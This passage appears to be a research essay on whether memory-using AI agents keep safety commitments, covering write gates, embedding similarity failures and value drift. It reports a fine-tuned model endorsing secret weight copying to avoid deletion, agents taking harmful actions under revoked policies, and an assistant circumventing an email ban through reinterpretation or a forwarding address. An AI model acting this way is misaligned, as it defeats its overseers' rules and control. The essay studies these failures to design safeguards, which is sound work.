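Critics also point to category proliferation, in which a network keeps creating categories until there are too many to be useful. One cause is that, without complement coding, a category's weights can shrink so far that it fails the match test for almost every input, and the network has to replace it. Carpenter and colleagues demonstrated this with random points in a square. The points kept producing new categories without complement coding, but when the network used it with vigilance at 0.4, eight box-shaped categories eventually covered the whole square.

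Complement coding doesn't remove every cause of category proliferation. Carpenter acknowledges that fast learning on noisy data can still cause it when a single winning category represents each input. Her alternative, distributed ART, spreads learning over several categories according to how active they are. Brito da Silva and colleagues say the difficulty is doing this without losing the speed and stability that make ART attractive.

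High vigilance also requires many categories, even with perfect data. A box with a total side length of *M*(1 − ρ) has the largest volume when all its sides equal 1 − ρ, so covering every possible event takes at least 1/(1 − ρ)ᴹ boxes. At a vigilance of 0.9, that is 100 boxes for two features and ten billion for ten. Real events occupy only a small part of this space, so an assistant would need far fewer. But each new category might require asking a manager another question, and managers who are asked too many questions may start approving everything.

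### Choosing and adapting vigilance

Much therefore depends on vigilance, which Brito da Silva and colleagues describe as the most important parameter in any ART model. They say users often set it by trial and error. ART users don't have to decide the number of categories in advance, but choosing a vigilance is no easier.

*Vigilance Adaptation in Adaptive Resonance Theory* (Meng and Tan, 2013) describes two rules that adjust each category's own vigilance during learning. One raises a category's vigilance when the category accepts an input and lowers it when the category rejects one, so that more categories take part. The other adjusts the vigilance of competing categories to reduce conflicts between the regions they accept. Both rules made fuzzy ART less sensitive to the starting vigilance value and usually produced better clusters.

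Better clustering doesn't necessarily make an agent safer. Under the first rule, the category "act without asking" would become more permissive each time it rejected a high-stakes event. The limit on drift would also weaken, because a box's size depends on the lowest vigilance used in its learning. Match tracking is safer in this respect because it only raises vigilance above the baseline. A company using adaptive vigilance could keep this protection by setting a minimum that learning couldn't lower.

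Another option is to use several levels of vigilance at once. *Deep ARTMAP* (Melton, Brito da Silva and colleagues, 2025) connects a chain of modules so that each broad category divides into narrower ones. A safety commitment could then apply to a broad category, such as anything sent outside the company, while the assistant learned new procedures in the narrower categories beneath it. This is an extrapolation, because the paper presents a general method for grouping data and doesn't test safety rules.

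Even a well-chosen vigilance doesn't protect against someone who designs inputs to pass the test. In *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP*, Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues (2026) used full knowledge of the network's categories to alter images slightly, and standard fuzzy ARTMAP models misclassified 89% to 100% of the altered images. Training on altered images made the models more robust, but it could also cause categories with different labels to overlap. After some of this training, the usual ordering of match scores reversed, so a threshold chosen for the original network no longer reliably indicated which inputs to trust.

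## Can a matching test protect an agent's memory?

An ART network changes an old category only when a new input closely matches it. Some recent agent memory systems apply a similar test to text, either to organise memories or as a write gate, which decides whether to add a new memory, merge it with an old one, ignore it or send it for review. The test can keep separate events apart and reduce costs. It is much less suited to protecting commitments, because a sentence that repeals a rule often looks more like the rule than a faithful restatement does.

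### Agent memories built on ART

*ARTEM* (Tan, Subagdja and Tan, 2026) combines a language model with an ART network that stores events. The model extracts each event's time, place, participants and content from a text. The network stores these in four channels, each with its own vigilance, and compares them using the match test from fuzzy ART. During storage, every channel has a vigilance of 1, the strictest possible setting, so the network keeps similar events separate. To answer a question, the network lowers vigilance to 0.98 or 0.99 in three of the channels and retrieves an event only if the event passes the test in every channel the question uses.

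The researchers tested the system on a synthetic book of 200 chapters. When a question had no matching event, the system nearly always recognised this, with an F1 score of 0.95. It scored 0.585 at putting events in order, compared with 0.290 for the best language model with the book in its context. It was worse than GPT-4o at finding a single event, scoring 0.68 to GPT-4o's 0.81.

A search that returns nothing when nothing matches would help the office assistant check whether it has permission to do something, but could be dangerous when it checks for prohibitions. If "send the draft to our partner" doesn't match the email ban closely enough, the search returns nothing, and the assistant may conclude that no rule applies.

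*MemoryART* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses vigilance to group events from medical consultations into episodes. A new event joins an existing episode if it is similar enough to the episode's prototype, a representation of what the episode is about. Otherwise it starts a new episode. Each event that joins changes the prototype, but the system keeps the individual events. On questions that spanned several consultations, GPT-4o mini scored 74.6 out of 100 with this memory and 48.8 with the best competing system. The researchers varied how many events the system retrieved and how many channels it compared, but not vigilance, so its contribution is unclear.

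Neither team tested safety. In *MemoryART*, the vigilance test doesn't apply to the agent's behaviour policies, which are in a separate profile that the system can edit during a conversation. An office assistant built this way could rewrite its email ban even while keeping an orderly record of last week's meetings. Fuzzy ART's limit on drift isn't guaranteed to hold for MemoryART's episodes either, because it depends on its specific matching and update rules, and MemoryART lets each channel use a different measure of similarity.

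### How SAGE decides what to remember

Many agent memory systems call a language model to decide what to do with each batch of new facts. *SAGE* (Wang, Brahma and Henao, 2026) replaces most of these calls with arithmetic. A language model still extracts candidate facts from the conversation. The software then turns each fact into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scales the embedding to length 1. The inner product of two of these embeddings is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

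The gate then takes three steps:

1. It calculates how well the *N* stored memories *m*ᵢ already cover a candidate *c*, using *s*(*c*) = (1/κ) log[(1/*N*) Σᵢ exp(κ *m*ᵢ · *c*)]. It converts this into a novelty score, ν = (1 − *s*)/2. The number κ sets how strongly the closest memories dominate, and the gate estimates it from how tightly the stored embeddings cluster.
2. It sets a novelty threshold τ. The target is 0.025 + 0.25*e*^(−2ρ), where ρ measures how densely the memories are packed. The threshold moves a tenth of the way to this target at each step, so that a burst of new memories doesn't shift it abruptly.
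3. It adds the candidate if ν is at least τ + 0.025 and ignores it if ν is below τ. In between, a language model merges it with an existing memory. If the store is empty, the gate adds the candidate without scoring it.

The score pools support from the whole store, so a fact near forty similar notes counts as less novel than a fact equally close to one isolated note. This would put a new rule about partners at a disadvantage in the office assistant's memory, which already has forty notes on the subject.

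Wang, Brahma and Henao compared SAGE with Mem0, a memory system that uses a language model for these decisions, on the LoCoMo conversation test. With all seven small open-weight models, SAGE's answers overlapped more with the correct ones, on average, than Mem0's did. With GPT-4o mini, SAGE reduced the cost of adding memories from $1.24 to $0.36 and the time from 39 to 16 minutes. A judge rated 52.2% of its answers correct, compared with 53.5% for Mem0. The gap was wider on questions about time, where SAGE scored 35.4% and Mem0 scored 42.7%. These scores measure average recall, which would barely change if the gate discarded one important rule.

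SAGE resembles a vigilance test in that it stores something new when existing memories don't cover it. Its threshold also falls as the store becomes denser, so a fact must be closer to old memories to be skipped, which is like raising vigilance. But fuzzy ART tests one category at a time and limits how far that category can stretch, whereas SAGE's merge step lets a language model rewrite an old memory without such a limit. SAGE also has no equivalent of match tracking, so a manager's correction wouldn't make its matching stricter next time.

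### Opposite rules in similar words

Suppose the assistant has stored "Outside email is forbidden", and a manager authorized to change the policy says "Outside email is now allowed". If the two sentences have a similarity of 0.96 and the ban is the only stored memory, the new sentence has a novelty of 0.02. That is below SAGE's lowest possible threshold of 0.025, so the gate ignores it and the assistant keeps refusing to send outside email.

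With 1,000 stored memories, only one of them related to the new sentence, and κ at 500, the novelty rises to about 0.027. At the lowest threshold, the gate would send the two sentences to a language model to merge, but at a threshold of 0.03 it would still discard the new one. The opposite change is more dangerous, because if the company allowed outside email for a month and then banned it again, the gate could discard the new ban as a repetition of the permission.

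A similarity of 0.96 is realistic. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) examined a deployed guard meant to detect when a rewrite changed an instruction's meaning. The guard raised an alarm if cosine similarity fell below 0.60. It caught none of 56 edits that changed the meaning, all of which scored at least 0.83. One edit changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. The scores were least useful for changes in quantity and for weakened obligations, such as "must" becoming "should". A merge could similarly turn the email ban into advice without raising an alarm.

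Frias explains that people can reverse an instruction by changing one word, but usually change many words when they restate it. Cosine similarity depends strongly on wording, so the reversal can score closer to the original than the restatement does. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) found the same problem in several embedding models by comparing sentences such as "The horse is white" with negations such as "The horse is not white." Every pair had a similarity between 0.6 and 1 in every model. On average, in 52% of cases, a sentence was closer to its negation than to a sentence that people had rated roughly similar.

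A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, Yadav (2026) found that contradictions had an average similarity of 0.812 to the original fact, compared with 0.800 for duplicates. A threshold high enough to keep most contradictions separate would therefore keep many duplicates separate too, and the memory would fill up with repetitions.

Embeddings do contain some information about reversals. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared the same number of words with the original, the two best embedding models ranked the paraphrase as closer about 79% to 90% of the time. But switching to the model that did best in the audit didn't fix the guard. Accounting for word overlap raised its accuracy to 75% on the examples used for development, but only to 53% on examples from a separate session, where guessing would score 50%. The tests used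 small sets of examples, mostly short software and clinical instructions, and only one deployed guard, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere.

The earlier fuzzy ART example kept invitations and contracts apart because stakes were one of its two features. An embedding has hundreds of numbers, and none is reserved for whether a sentence forbids or allows something. Separate channels like ARTEM's might fix this, although this is an untested inference. Each memory could have a channel for whether it forbids, allows or requires an action, with that channel's vigilance set to 1. If the language model filled in the channel correctly, the two email sentences would never merge, however similar their wording. Spending limits would need another channel for amounts.

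### Detecting a conflict and deciding who wins

Some systems check for contradictions as well as similarity. *MELD* (2026), a method for combining the memories of several agents, compares both the meaning and the context of claims. If two statements say that a company must keep customer data for seven years, it merges them when both concern the European Union, but links them without merging them when one concerns the United States. It never silently resolves a contradiction it detects, but it can merge contradictory claims if it misses the contradiction.

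Yadav instead splits simple facts into a subject, a relation and a value, such as "the service", "runs on port" and "8000". If a new fact has the same subject and relation but a different value, it replaces the old one. On four sets of changing facts, the system answered 95% to 100% of questions correctly, compared with 20% to 47% for ordinary retrieval. Yadav makes the product that was tested, and the test facts followed simple templates.

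This rule could detect that the two email sentences conflict, but it would always let the newer one replace the older one. The external lawyer could cancel the ban by saying that outside email is allowed. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns against always favouring the newest statement. A new statement might describe a later situation, correct an error, or be true only in a different context. For a commitment, the gate would also have to check whether the speaker was allowed to change it.

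Keeping both statements avoids choosing the wrong one. *MEMOIR* (2026) uses a model to merge conflicting notes and instructs it to preserve both statements, along with any dates or conditions. The merged note can replace the originals only if it is at least 10% shorter, keeps at least 45% of the important words, and receives at least 60% of model judges' votes for having lost nothing. The word check ignores common words, which in many such systems include "not", so it could miss a lost negation, though the judges might catch it. Even a perfect merge would leave the assistant with two conflicting rules and no way to tell which is in force.

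Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave memory systems an old policy that permitted a harmful action and a new one that prohibited it. In the two setups that returned both policies, the old one always ranked first, and agents took the harmful action in 43% of 1,620 trials. In one of these setups, the researchers had switched off a filter that normally hides expired records. When the software filtered out records marked as revoked, no agent took the harmful action. Telling the model to disregard superseded facts reduced the rate only to 37%, because nothing in the text showed which policy was old.

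The researchers also built a guard for records with no such mark. It looks for conflicting facts and withholds the older one. It worked well with one memory system, but with another, agents still took the harmful action in 315 of 810 trials. The guard also sometimes withheld current facts. An early version used the order of the search results to infer which policy was newer, and in one setup this raised the rate of harmful actions from 0% to 100%. A write gate therefore has to record when a rule was replaced, and the software has to check that record every time it loads a memory.

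### Weighing the evidence for a memory

A different kind of gate checks whether there is good reason to believe a candidate memory. *When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) describes one called GovMem. Five agents can repeat a claim because they all copied it from the same note, so GovMem groups similar observations and estimates how many are independent. It also looks for evidence against the claim and checks where the claim applies. It then promotes the claim to long-term memory, rejects it or sends it to a person.

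In synthetic tests, 59.7% of the memories promoted by counting repetitions alone should not have been promoted. GovMem reduced this to 4.0%, still promoted 96% of the valid memories and sent 15% of candidates for review. On 120 candidates from the researchers' own project, its false promotion rate was 3.2%, compared with 37.1% for a gate that checked only sources and scope. But it sent 69% of candidates for review and automatically promoted only 45% of the valid ones. A simpler rule sent every claim without independent support for review. It had a similar false promotion rate (3.3%), but promoted 88% of the valid memories and sent only 49% of candidates for review.

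Two reviewers labelled 133 candidate memories drawn from public records of coding agents at work. After resolving their disagreements, they judged none safe to promote automatically. Eleven had passed an automated check for verification, but the supposed evidence was mostly routine test output, file listings or the agent's own account of its debugging. The researchers had chosen these memories partly because they looked suspicious, so the result gives little evidence of how often ordinary memories are safe. They prepared a test of whether bad memories would harm later decisions, but did not run it.

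Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, found that once a false belief entered a shared memory and nothing there contradicted it, an agent relying on that memory repeated it 97% to 99% of the time. Removing duplicates hardly helped, because it mostly merged new copies of a false claim into the stored one. Policies that required independent support, including GovMem's simpler rule, admitted 12% to 31% of false claims but only 5% to 13% of true ones.

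Independent support is the wrong test for a commitment. The email ban needs only one source, the manager who issued it, and five employees who independently ignore it can't repeal it.

Judging the source directly worked better in this study. When a gate admitted only recent, uncontradicted claims from authoritative types of source, 6% to 9% of answers repeated a false claim, compared with 22% to 47% under the other policies that still answered questions. However, the gate admitted at most 48% of true claims, and it relied on each source's declared type, which could be wrong.

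Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence*, combine several considerations in one score:

*S* = *w*₁ × reputation + *w*₂ × novelty + *w*₃ × reliability

Reputation describes the person or organisation behind the claim, and reliability describes the type of source, such as a peer-reviewed paper. If the score reaches a threshold, the claim enters the active memory. Otherwise the system archives the claim and can restore it later. In a test with 10 correct facts and 40 misleading ones, this gate raised accuracy from 13% to 100%. The test suited the method, because all the correct facts came from reputable sources and all the misleading ones from poor sources.

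For the office assistant, suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.6. The manager's statement that outside email is now allowed might score 1 for reputation and reliability and 0.04 for novelty, for a total of about 0.81. The same statement from the external lawyer, with 0.9 for reputation and reliability, would total about 0.73. Both statements would enter the active memory, even though the lawyer has no authority to allow outside email, because a high credibility score can make up for a complete lack of authority in a weighted sum.

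### A gate built around commitments

These findings suggest a different design for the office assistant, but they come from separate studies, none of which tested the whole design. The company would keep its commitments in protected text, as in constraint pinning, and the gate could not edit them. The gate would compare every candidate memory with the full list of commitments, because a search for similar memories might miss the relevant one.

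SAGE treats a new memory's closeness to an old one as a reason to discard it. When the old memory is a safety commitment, closeness should instead trigger a more careful check. The gate could still ignore an exact copy of the email ban, but it would not merge or discard anything else about outside email. A separate model would check whether the new memory contradicted the commitment, weakened it or added an exception. Authority would be a separate requirement that credibility could not satisfy, and it would be based on labels the software assigned from the original message. The old rule would stay in force during any review.

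| Candidate memory | What a similarity gate might do | What the proposed gate would do |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague prefers a larger font | Add it | Add it |
| The lawyer says partners receive drafts by email | Add it or merge it with other partner notes | Keep it as the lawyer's claim and leave the ban in force |
| A manager says outside email is now allowed | Ignore it or merge it with the ban | Ask the manager to confirm, then change the protected rule |
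| "Partners need no confirmation" | Add it | Ask which actions this covers |

The gate can't compare a note with a norm the assistant learned in training, so it could handle the last example only if the company had written down that the assistant must ask before taking irreversible actions.

The design would give up some of SAGE's savings. If the assistant proposed 30 memories a day and the company had 20 commitments, the gate would need 600 comparisons, or 30 longer model calls, each including the full list. Human review is probably the larger burden. At GovMem's review rate of 69%, a manager would have to check about 21 of those 30 memories, and even the simpler rule would leave about 15. Reviewing only memories that affect a commitment should reduce this, but how much depends on the office. Many of the assistant's notes concern partners, and a cautious conflict check might flag most of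 them.

A less cautious check would miss real conflicts. Frias tested a model trained to recognise contradictions, and its accuracy at spotting changed instructions fell almost to chance on examples from a separate session. A stronger language model might do better, but the company would need to test it on the company's own rules, including changes from "must" to "should" and from one spending limit to another. Review also delays legitimate changes, so the assistant might refuse to email partners for a day after the company had decided to allow it.

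The forty accurate notes about partners would have passed any write gate, and they can still push the email ban out of the search results. The software therefore has to load the ban whenever the assistant is about to send an email, whatever the search returns.

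## Does a commitment keep its meaning when the agent's concepts change?

Even if the software pins the wording of the email ban and loads it every time, the assistant still has to decide whom the ban covers. The ban forbids email to anyone outside the company, so its effect depends on what the assistant takes "outside" to mean. A note such as "Partners are part of our extended team" could easily pass a check for conflicts with the ban because it doesn't mention email. But an assistant that relied on the note might conclude that the ban doesn't cover partners.

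### Is a partner outside the company?

When staff first used the term, "partner" meant someone outside the company, so the ban applied. What the assistant learns later can affect whether the ban still applies.

Some learning shows the assistant more cases that a rule covers. For example, it may learn that an address it thought was a colleague's belongs to the external lawyer. The ban now applies to that address too, and the manager who wrote it would agree that it should.

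Other learning reveals cases that the manager's instruction doesn't settle. Suppose the company buys half of a partner firm, or gives the lawyer a desk and a company email address for six months. The manager probably never considered such a case, so rereading the instruction won't settle whether the ban applies. The assistant should ask, and follow the ban until it gets an answer.

The assistant can also use what it learns to explain the rule away. It might note that partners sign confidentiality agreements, read the same drafts as colleagues and attend the same meetings, and conclude that they aren't really outsiders. These observations may all be true, but nobody at the company has decided that they justify an exception.

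The same fact can point to a gap in a commitment or serve as an excuse for ignoring it. The lawyer's new address might reflect a real change in her status, or the IT department might have changed it for convenience. The assistant can't tell which from the address alone.

### Replacing the agent's model of the world

An agent with a precisely defined goal can have the same problem, as de Blanc showed in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He considers an agent with a utility function, which assigns a value to each state in the agent's model of the world, or ontology. If the agent adopts a better ontology, the old states may no longer exist in it, leaving the agent unable to tell what its goal requires. For example, a programmer might define the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature in terms of the movement of atoms, but an agent that switched to quantum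 physics might have no atoms in its model.

One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal by what the agent perceives, since its sensors stay the same when its theories change. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people care about the world, and sensor signals are only a proxy for it that the agent may learn to manipulate. In the office example, the equivalent rule would be that every recipient's address must end in the company's domain name. No new concept can change what that rule means, but an assistant trying to help could set up a company address that forwards to the lawyer.

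De Blanc's own proposal is to translate the goal. For each state *s* in the new ontology, a mapping φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each old state *o*. The new utility is the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

*U*(new)(*s*) = Σₒ φ(*o* | *s*) *U*(old)(*o*)

To find φ, he searches for a pair of mappings, one in each direction, that make the two models' behavior match as closely as possible. The agent should be able to translate a new state into old terms, use the old model to predict what an action will do, translate the prediction back, and get nearly the same result as it would from the new model directly. The two models should also predict the same observations for the agent.

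He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that there are five squares. The best mapping from ten runs matched the new ends with the old ends, and the new second and fourth squares with the old second and third. It split the new middle square almost evenly between the old second and third. The right end kept its utility of 1 and every other square had 0, which is the intuitive answer.

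The goal survived because it concerned a square with a clear counterpart. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the same mapping would have given the new middle square a utility of about 0.5. A partner could pose the same problem for the assistant, which started with only the concepts of colleague and outsider. Suppose emailing a draft is worth 6 points and emailing an outsider carries a penalty of 10. The assistant would not email a draft to an outsider, since the total is −4. If the mapping treats a partner as half colleague and half outsider, the expected penalty falls to 5, the total becomes +1, and the assistant sends the draft. If the commitment were instead a constraint that applied whenever the recipient might be an outsider, it would not weaken in this way.

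The mapping also depends only on how states behave and what the agent observes, not on the utility function. Partners who answer emails and return drafts much as colleagues do could therefore map mostly to "colleague", even if the company imposed the ban for a reason that never shows in their behaviour, such as having no legal control over them.

De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, becomes impractical for large models, and assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same. A language model has no explicit utility function or list of states to translate, so the method applies to the assistant only by analogy. His suggestion to settle the translation before the agent starts work is still useful here. The company could define "outside" in advance as "not employed by the company, whatever other category the person belongs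 to". This would cover partners, contractors and most categories invented later, though someone would still have to decide who counts as outside after a merger.

### Can a new belief change a goal?

Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that what a commitment means in practice can change even if the goal stays the same. A child who learns that meat comes from killing animals may become a vegetarian without gaining any new concern for animals. Similarly, an agent might conclude that "people" includes some animals or AI systems, and store this as a memory. It would still aim to be helpful, harmless and honest to people, but would apply those values very differently.

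Herd accepts that most learning only helps an agent pursue its goals more effectively. But developers can't easily block the exceptions, because a belief like "LLM agents are a type of person" can enter memory by the same route as "reports go in this folder". His evidence that such exceptions occur in real models was anecdotal, and he called for experiments.

Juggins (2026), in *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour*, ran an experiment close to Herd's example. He fine-tuned the model Qwen3-32B on 6,903 synthetic documents about an invented research consortium that concludes in 2027 that certain advanced AI agents are moral persons. The model then answered 50 questions about an AI system that had stolen bitcoin from its user and said it deserved payment for degrading work. The share of answers that sided with the AI rose from almost none to 38%. Putting a summary of the consortium's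 findings in the prompt had an even larger effect.

Juggins next had another model conduct longer tests in seven scenarios, with five runs of each. In an interview about AI welfare, the fine-tuned model called itself a moral person, although the consortium's finding covered only 11 other systems. It also endorsed secretly copying its weights to another server to avoid deletion. In five workplace scenarios, including one where it could interfere with its shutdown, it behaved much like the original model. In the seventh scenario, it invented tool calls, which made the results hard to interpret. The new belief seemed to matter mainly when something in the conversation cued it, such as the year 2027.

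The experiment used one model and few runs, and the judge also marked the model down for insisting that the consortium existed. But the results suggest that a new fact can greatly change a model's statements about its commitments without changing most of its behavior. Juggins leaves open whether the model's values changed or whether it still valued moral persons but now counted more things as moral persons. The second possibility is at least as worrying for someone relying on a commitment, because its wording would be the same and a check of the model's stated values might find nothing wrong.

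How the model acquired the belief affects how easily someone can correct it. Slocum and colleagues, whose procedure Juggins followed, report on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog that models trained on synthetic documents kept believing the facts in them when challenged directly and when reasoning at length, while models that had only read a fact in the prompt tended to abandon it under pressure. So the company could probably talk the assistant out of a mistaken note about partners more easily than out of a mistake in its weights, and deleting the note would be easier still.

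An agent's views can also shift without any decisive new fact. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after a task. They also observed which tools the models chose when each choice implied a position. In one task, two models debated moral dilemmas and safety questions for ten rounds. In another, a model read long political texts. The table gives the percentage of positions that changed.

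| Model | Debate, stated | Debate, acted on | Reading, stated | Reading, acted on |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |

GPT-5 changed its stated position in up to 72.7% of cases when another model used persuasion techniques on it. Stated positions shifted early in these conversations, while actions kept changing as the conversations grew longer. The rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary rules, because the researchers chose safety questions on which models already disagreed. The models also date from 2025. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4's actions changed more often than its statements did, so someone who asks the assistant what it thinks of partners could underestimate how much its conduct has changed.

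### Three routes to changed values

Subramani and Arike's 2026 series of posts, *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, considers agents that learn much more on the job than today's do. The third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes three ways such agents' values might change.

The first is that developers lose control over what the agent learns from. During training, a developer can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour. Once deployed, the agent learns from whatever its job rewards, much as people paid by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time. If the company judged its assistant by how quickly partners received their drafts, the ban would make it harder for the assistant to score well.

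The second is value systematisation, the researcher Richard Ngo's term for coming to treat several old values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. Some people, for example, start with ordinary moral intuitions and end up as utilitarians, who care mainly about maximising welfare. The assistant might decide that the ban, the habit of asking first and the duty to help staff all serve the company's interests. That could be accurate, but if the assistant then treated those interests as the real commitment, it would ignore the ban whenever sending a draft seemed good for business.

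According to the post, agents will probably reflect on their values when goals conflict, when developers encourage reflection, when a situation is unlike anything in training, or when their ontology changes. Its example of an ontological change is the philosopher Derek Parfit, who came to believe that personal identity consists only in psychological continuity. He inferred that it makes little sense to care greatly about one's own future while being indifferent to other people's. An agent that valued conscious welfare and then decided that consciousness doesn't exist might similarly shift its concern to something else, keep it unchanged, or lose it.

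Finally, values could spread between agents through shared memories or shared weight updates. If ten assistants shared one memory store and one of them concluded that partners count as colleagues, that conclusion could reach the other nine. Values that motivate an agent to influence its successors might spread especially well.

All three risks are greater if an agent can drift arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested. They are also greater if nobody can read what the agent has learned, which is more likely when the learning is in its weights.

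The post also lists benefits. Readable memories would give monitors something to check besides the agent's reasoning and actions. Developers could correct a mistake soon after it appeared instead of waiting for the next model. An agent that remembered its past actions could explain them better, if it was honest. However, the post says that methods that work well for learning skills may not work as well for learning values.

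A commenter objected that the post had omitted wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. The respondent agreed that wireheading deserved a mention and that continual learning makes it more likely, but considered it less central because a model could also hijack its reward during ordinary training. The commenter also suggested three further benefits: an agent and its overseer could improve together, what an agent chooses to remember might reveal its values more reliably than what it says, and an agent that persists could make commitments and deals. The respondent accepted these points. I am less sure that what an agent remembers reveals its values, because Zhan and colleagues found that models often dropped a claim's source when they wrote the claim down, which looks more like carelessness than a sign of what they value.

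The case for systematisation still rests mostly on argument. Critics say that an agent might reflect only on its strategies, or that good training might give it values that survive reflection. In a small survey for the series, *Perspectives on continual learning*, eight of nine safety researchers expected such agents to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected early transformative agents to drift significantly as a result.

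### Fixed rules or explained principles?

A developer can write a commitment as a fixed rule or explain its purpose and let the agent judge new cases. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, gives arguments for both. Rules are predictable, make violations easy to spot, and are harder for a manipulator to get around. But they can't anticipate every situation, and following one rigidly can defeat its purpose.

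The company could face this problem if it sold a division whose staff kept their old email addresses for a month. A rule based on addresses would let the assistant send confidential drafts to people who now worked for a competitor. If the assistant knew the ban was meant to keep contract terms inside the company until legal review, it could recognise these former colleagues as outsiders.

The same explanation could also help the assistant justify ignoring the ban. The external lawyer might point out that she has signed a confidentiality agreement and that the legal department approved a nearly identical draft last week. The ban's purpose would then seem satisfied, and an assistant that followed only purposes might send the draft. Geng and colleagues' persuasion results suggest that this danger is real, though they did not compare explained commitments with unexplained ones.

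Askell and colleagues generally favour judgement, and argue that unexplained rules can generalise badly. A model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping. This is Anthropic's understanding of its own models, and the constitution gives no measurements to support it. Askell and colleagues reserve firm rules for cases where errors would be severe, judgement may be unreliable, or flexibility would give people a reason to manipulate the model. The email ban seems to meet at least the last condition, since an outsider who wants a draft would otherwise have a reason to persuade the assistant that she is not an outsider.

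OpenAI's revised Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, also combines the two approaches. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision keeps firm safety boundaries and a chain of command for resolving conflicts between instructions. It also adds guidance on how memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want.

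That last addition could help or harm the assistant. The forty partner notes are good evidence that staff want partners to have their drafts quickly, but not that the company has lifted its ban. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases, where a commitment's meaning is most at risk. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the revision, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

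It is an open question whether explained commitments last longer than fixed ones as an agent learns. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, the fourth post in the series, proposes asking models to revise different constitutions repeatedly, to see which ones they stop changing. Stability wouldn't show that a constitution is good, since a model could also settle on bad principles.

For the office assistant, I would keep the ban as a fixed rule and record its purpose with it. The assistant could use the purpose to recognise new cases that call for caution, such as the former colleagues, but not to create exceptions. If the ban seemed pointless in some case, the assistant would tell a manager and wait. This would sometimes delay a harmless email. It could also make the assistant steadily more restrictive, so someone would need to review the cases it had added.

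Anthropic's constitution applies a similar restriction to its highest priority. Under it, Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight even when confident in its reasoning, because training may have given it mistaken values that it can't detect. But the concepts in this commitment can shift too. Juggins's fine-tuned model still professed respect for oversight and said that disabling its own shutdown would subvert its operator's control, but it said it wouldn't consider secretly copying its weights a violation of the operator's authority. Listing specific forbidden acts alongside the principle would leave less room for such exceptions, although no list would be complete.

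### Who may revise a commitment?

Commitments do need to change. The company may have good reasons to let its assistant email partners, and Askell and colleagues expect that parts of their constitution will later look misguided or even deeply wrong. OpenAI writes the Model Spec and sets the outer boundaries, application developers give instructions within those boundaries, and users give instructions within the limits set by both. In the office example, a manager responsible for the email policy could lift the ban but an employee couldn't, and neither could remove the limits set by the model's developer.

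The assistant should not revise a commitment on the strength of its own reasoning alone, but that reasoning can give someone else a reason to revise it. Anthropic's constitution, as quoted in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, says that Anthropic wants to know if Claude comes to disagree after genuine reflection. Mowshowitz goes further in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, suggesting that Anthropic always consult Askell and the latest Claude Opus model before changing the document, and say so publicly if it overrides either of them. This would make revisions easier to scrutinise while leaving the decision with Anthropic.

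A legitimate revision can normally be traced to a decision. Someone entitled to change the rule decided to change it before the assistant acted, knowing which cases the change would affect. Erosion builds up from small inferences, and nobody can say when the rule changed. If the assistant finds itself believing that partners are no longer outsiders, it can look for such a decision. An authority label on each note would help it check who made a statement, but it would also have to check what that person was deciding. For example, a manager with the authority to change the ban doesn't change it by writing "Our partners are family" at the end of a newsletter.

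The timing of a reinterpretation is another clue. If the assistant first doubts that a partner is an outsider while someone is waiting for it to send that partner a contract, the doubt deserves more suspicion than if it arose while the assistant was updating the staff directory. The conclusion may still be correct, so suspicious timing is a reason to ask rather than to reject it.

The assistant could also give the original ban and the current case to a fresh copy of the model without its notes. If the copy classifies the lawyer as an outsider and the assistant doesn't, something in the notes caused the disagreement. It might be a real change, such as the purchase of the lawyer's firm, or just forty friendly emails. The comparison doesn't show which, because the copy lacks both the legitimate news and the misleading context. The assistant would have to show the manager the notes behind its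 new reading and ask whether she meant the ban to cover this case.

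## How can a learning agent be tested for lasting commitments?

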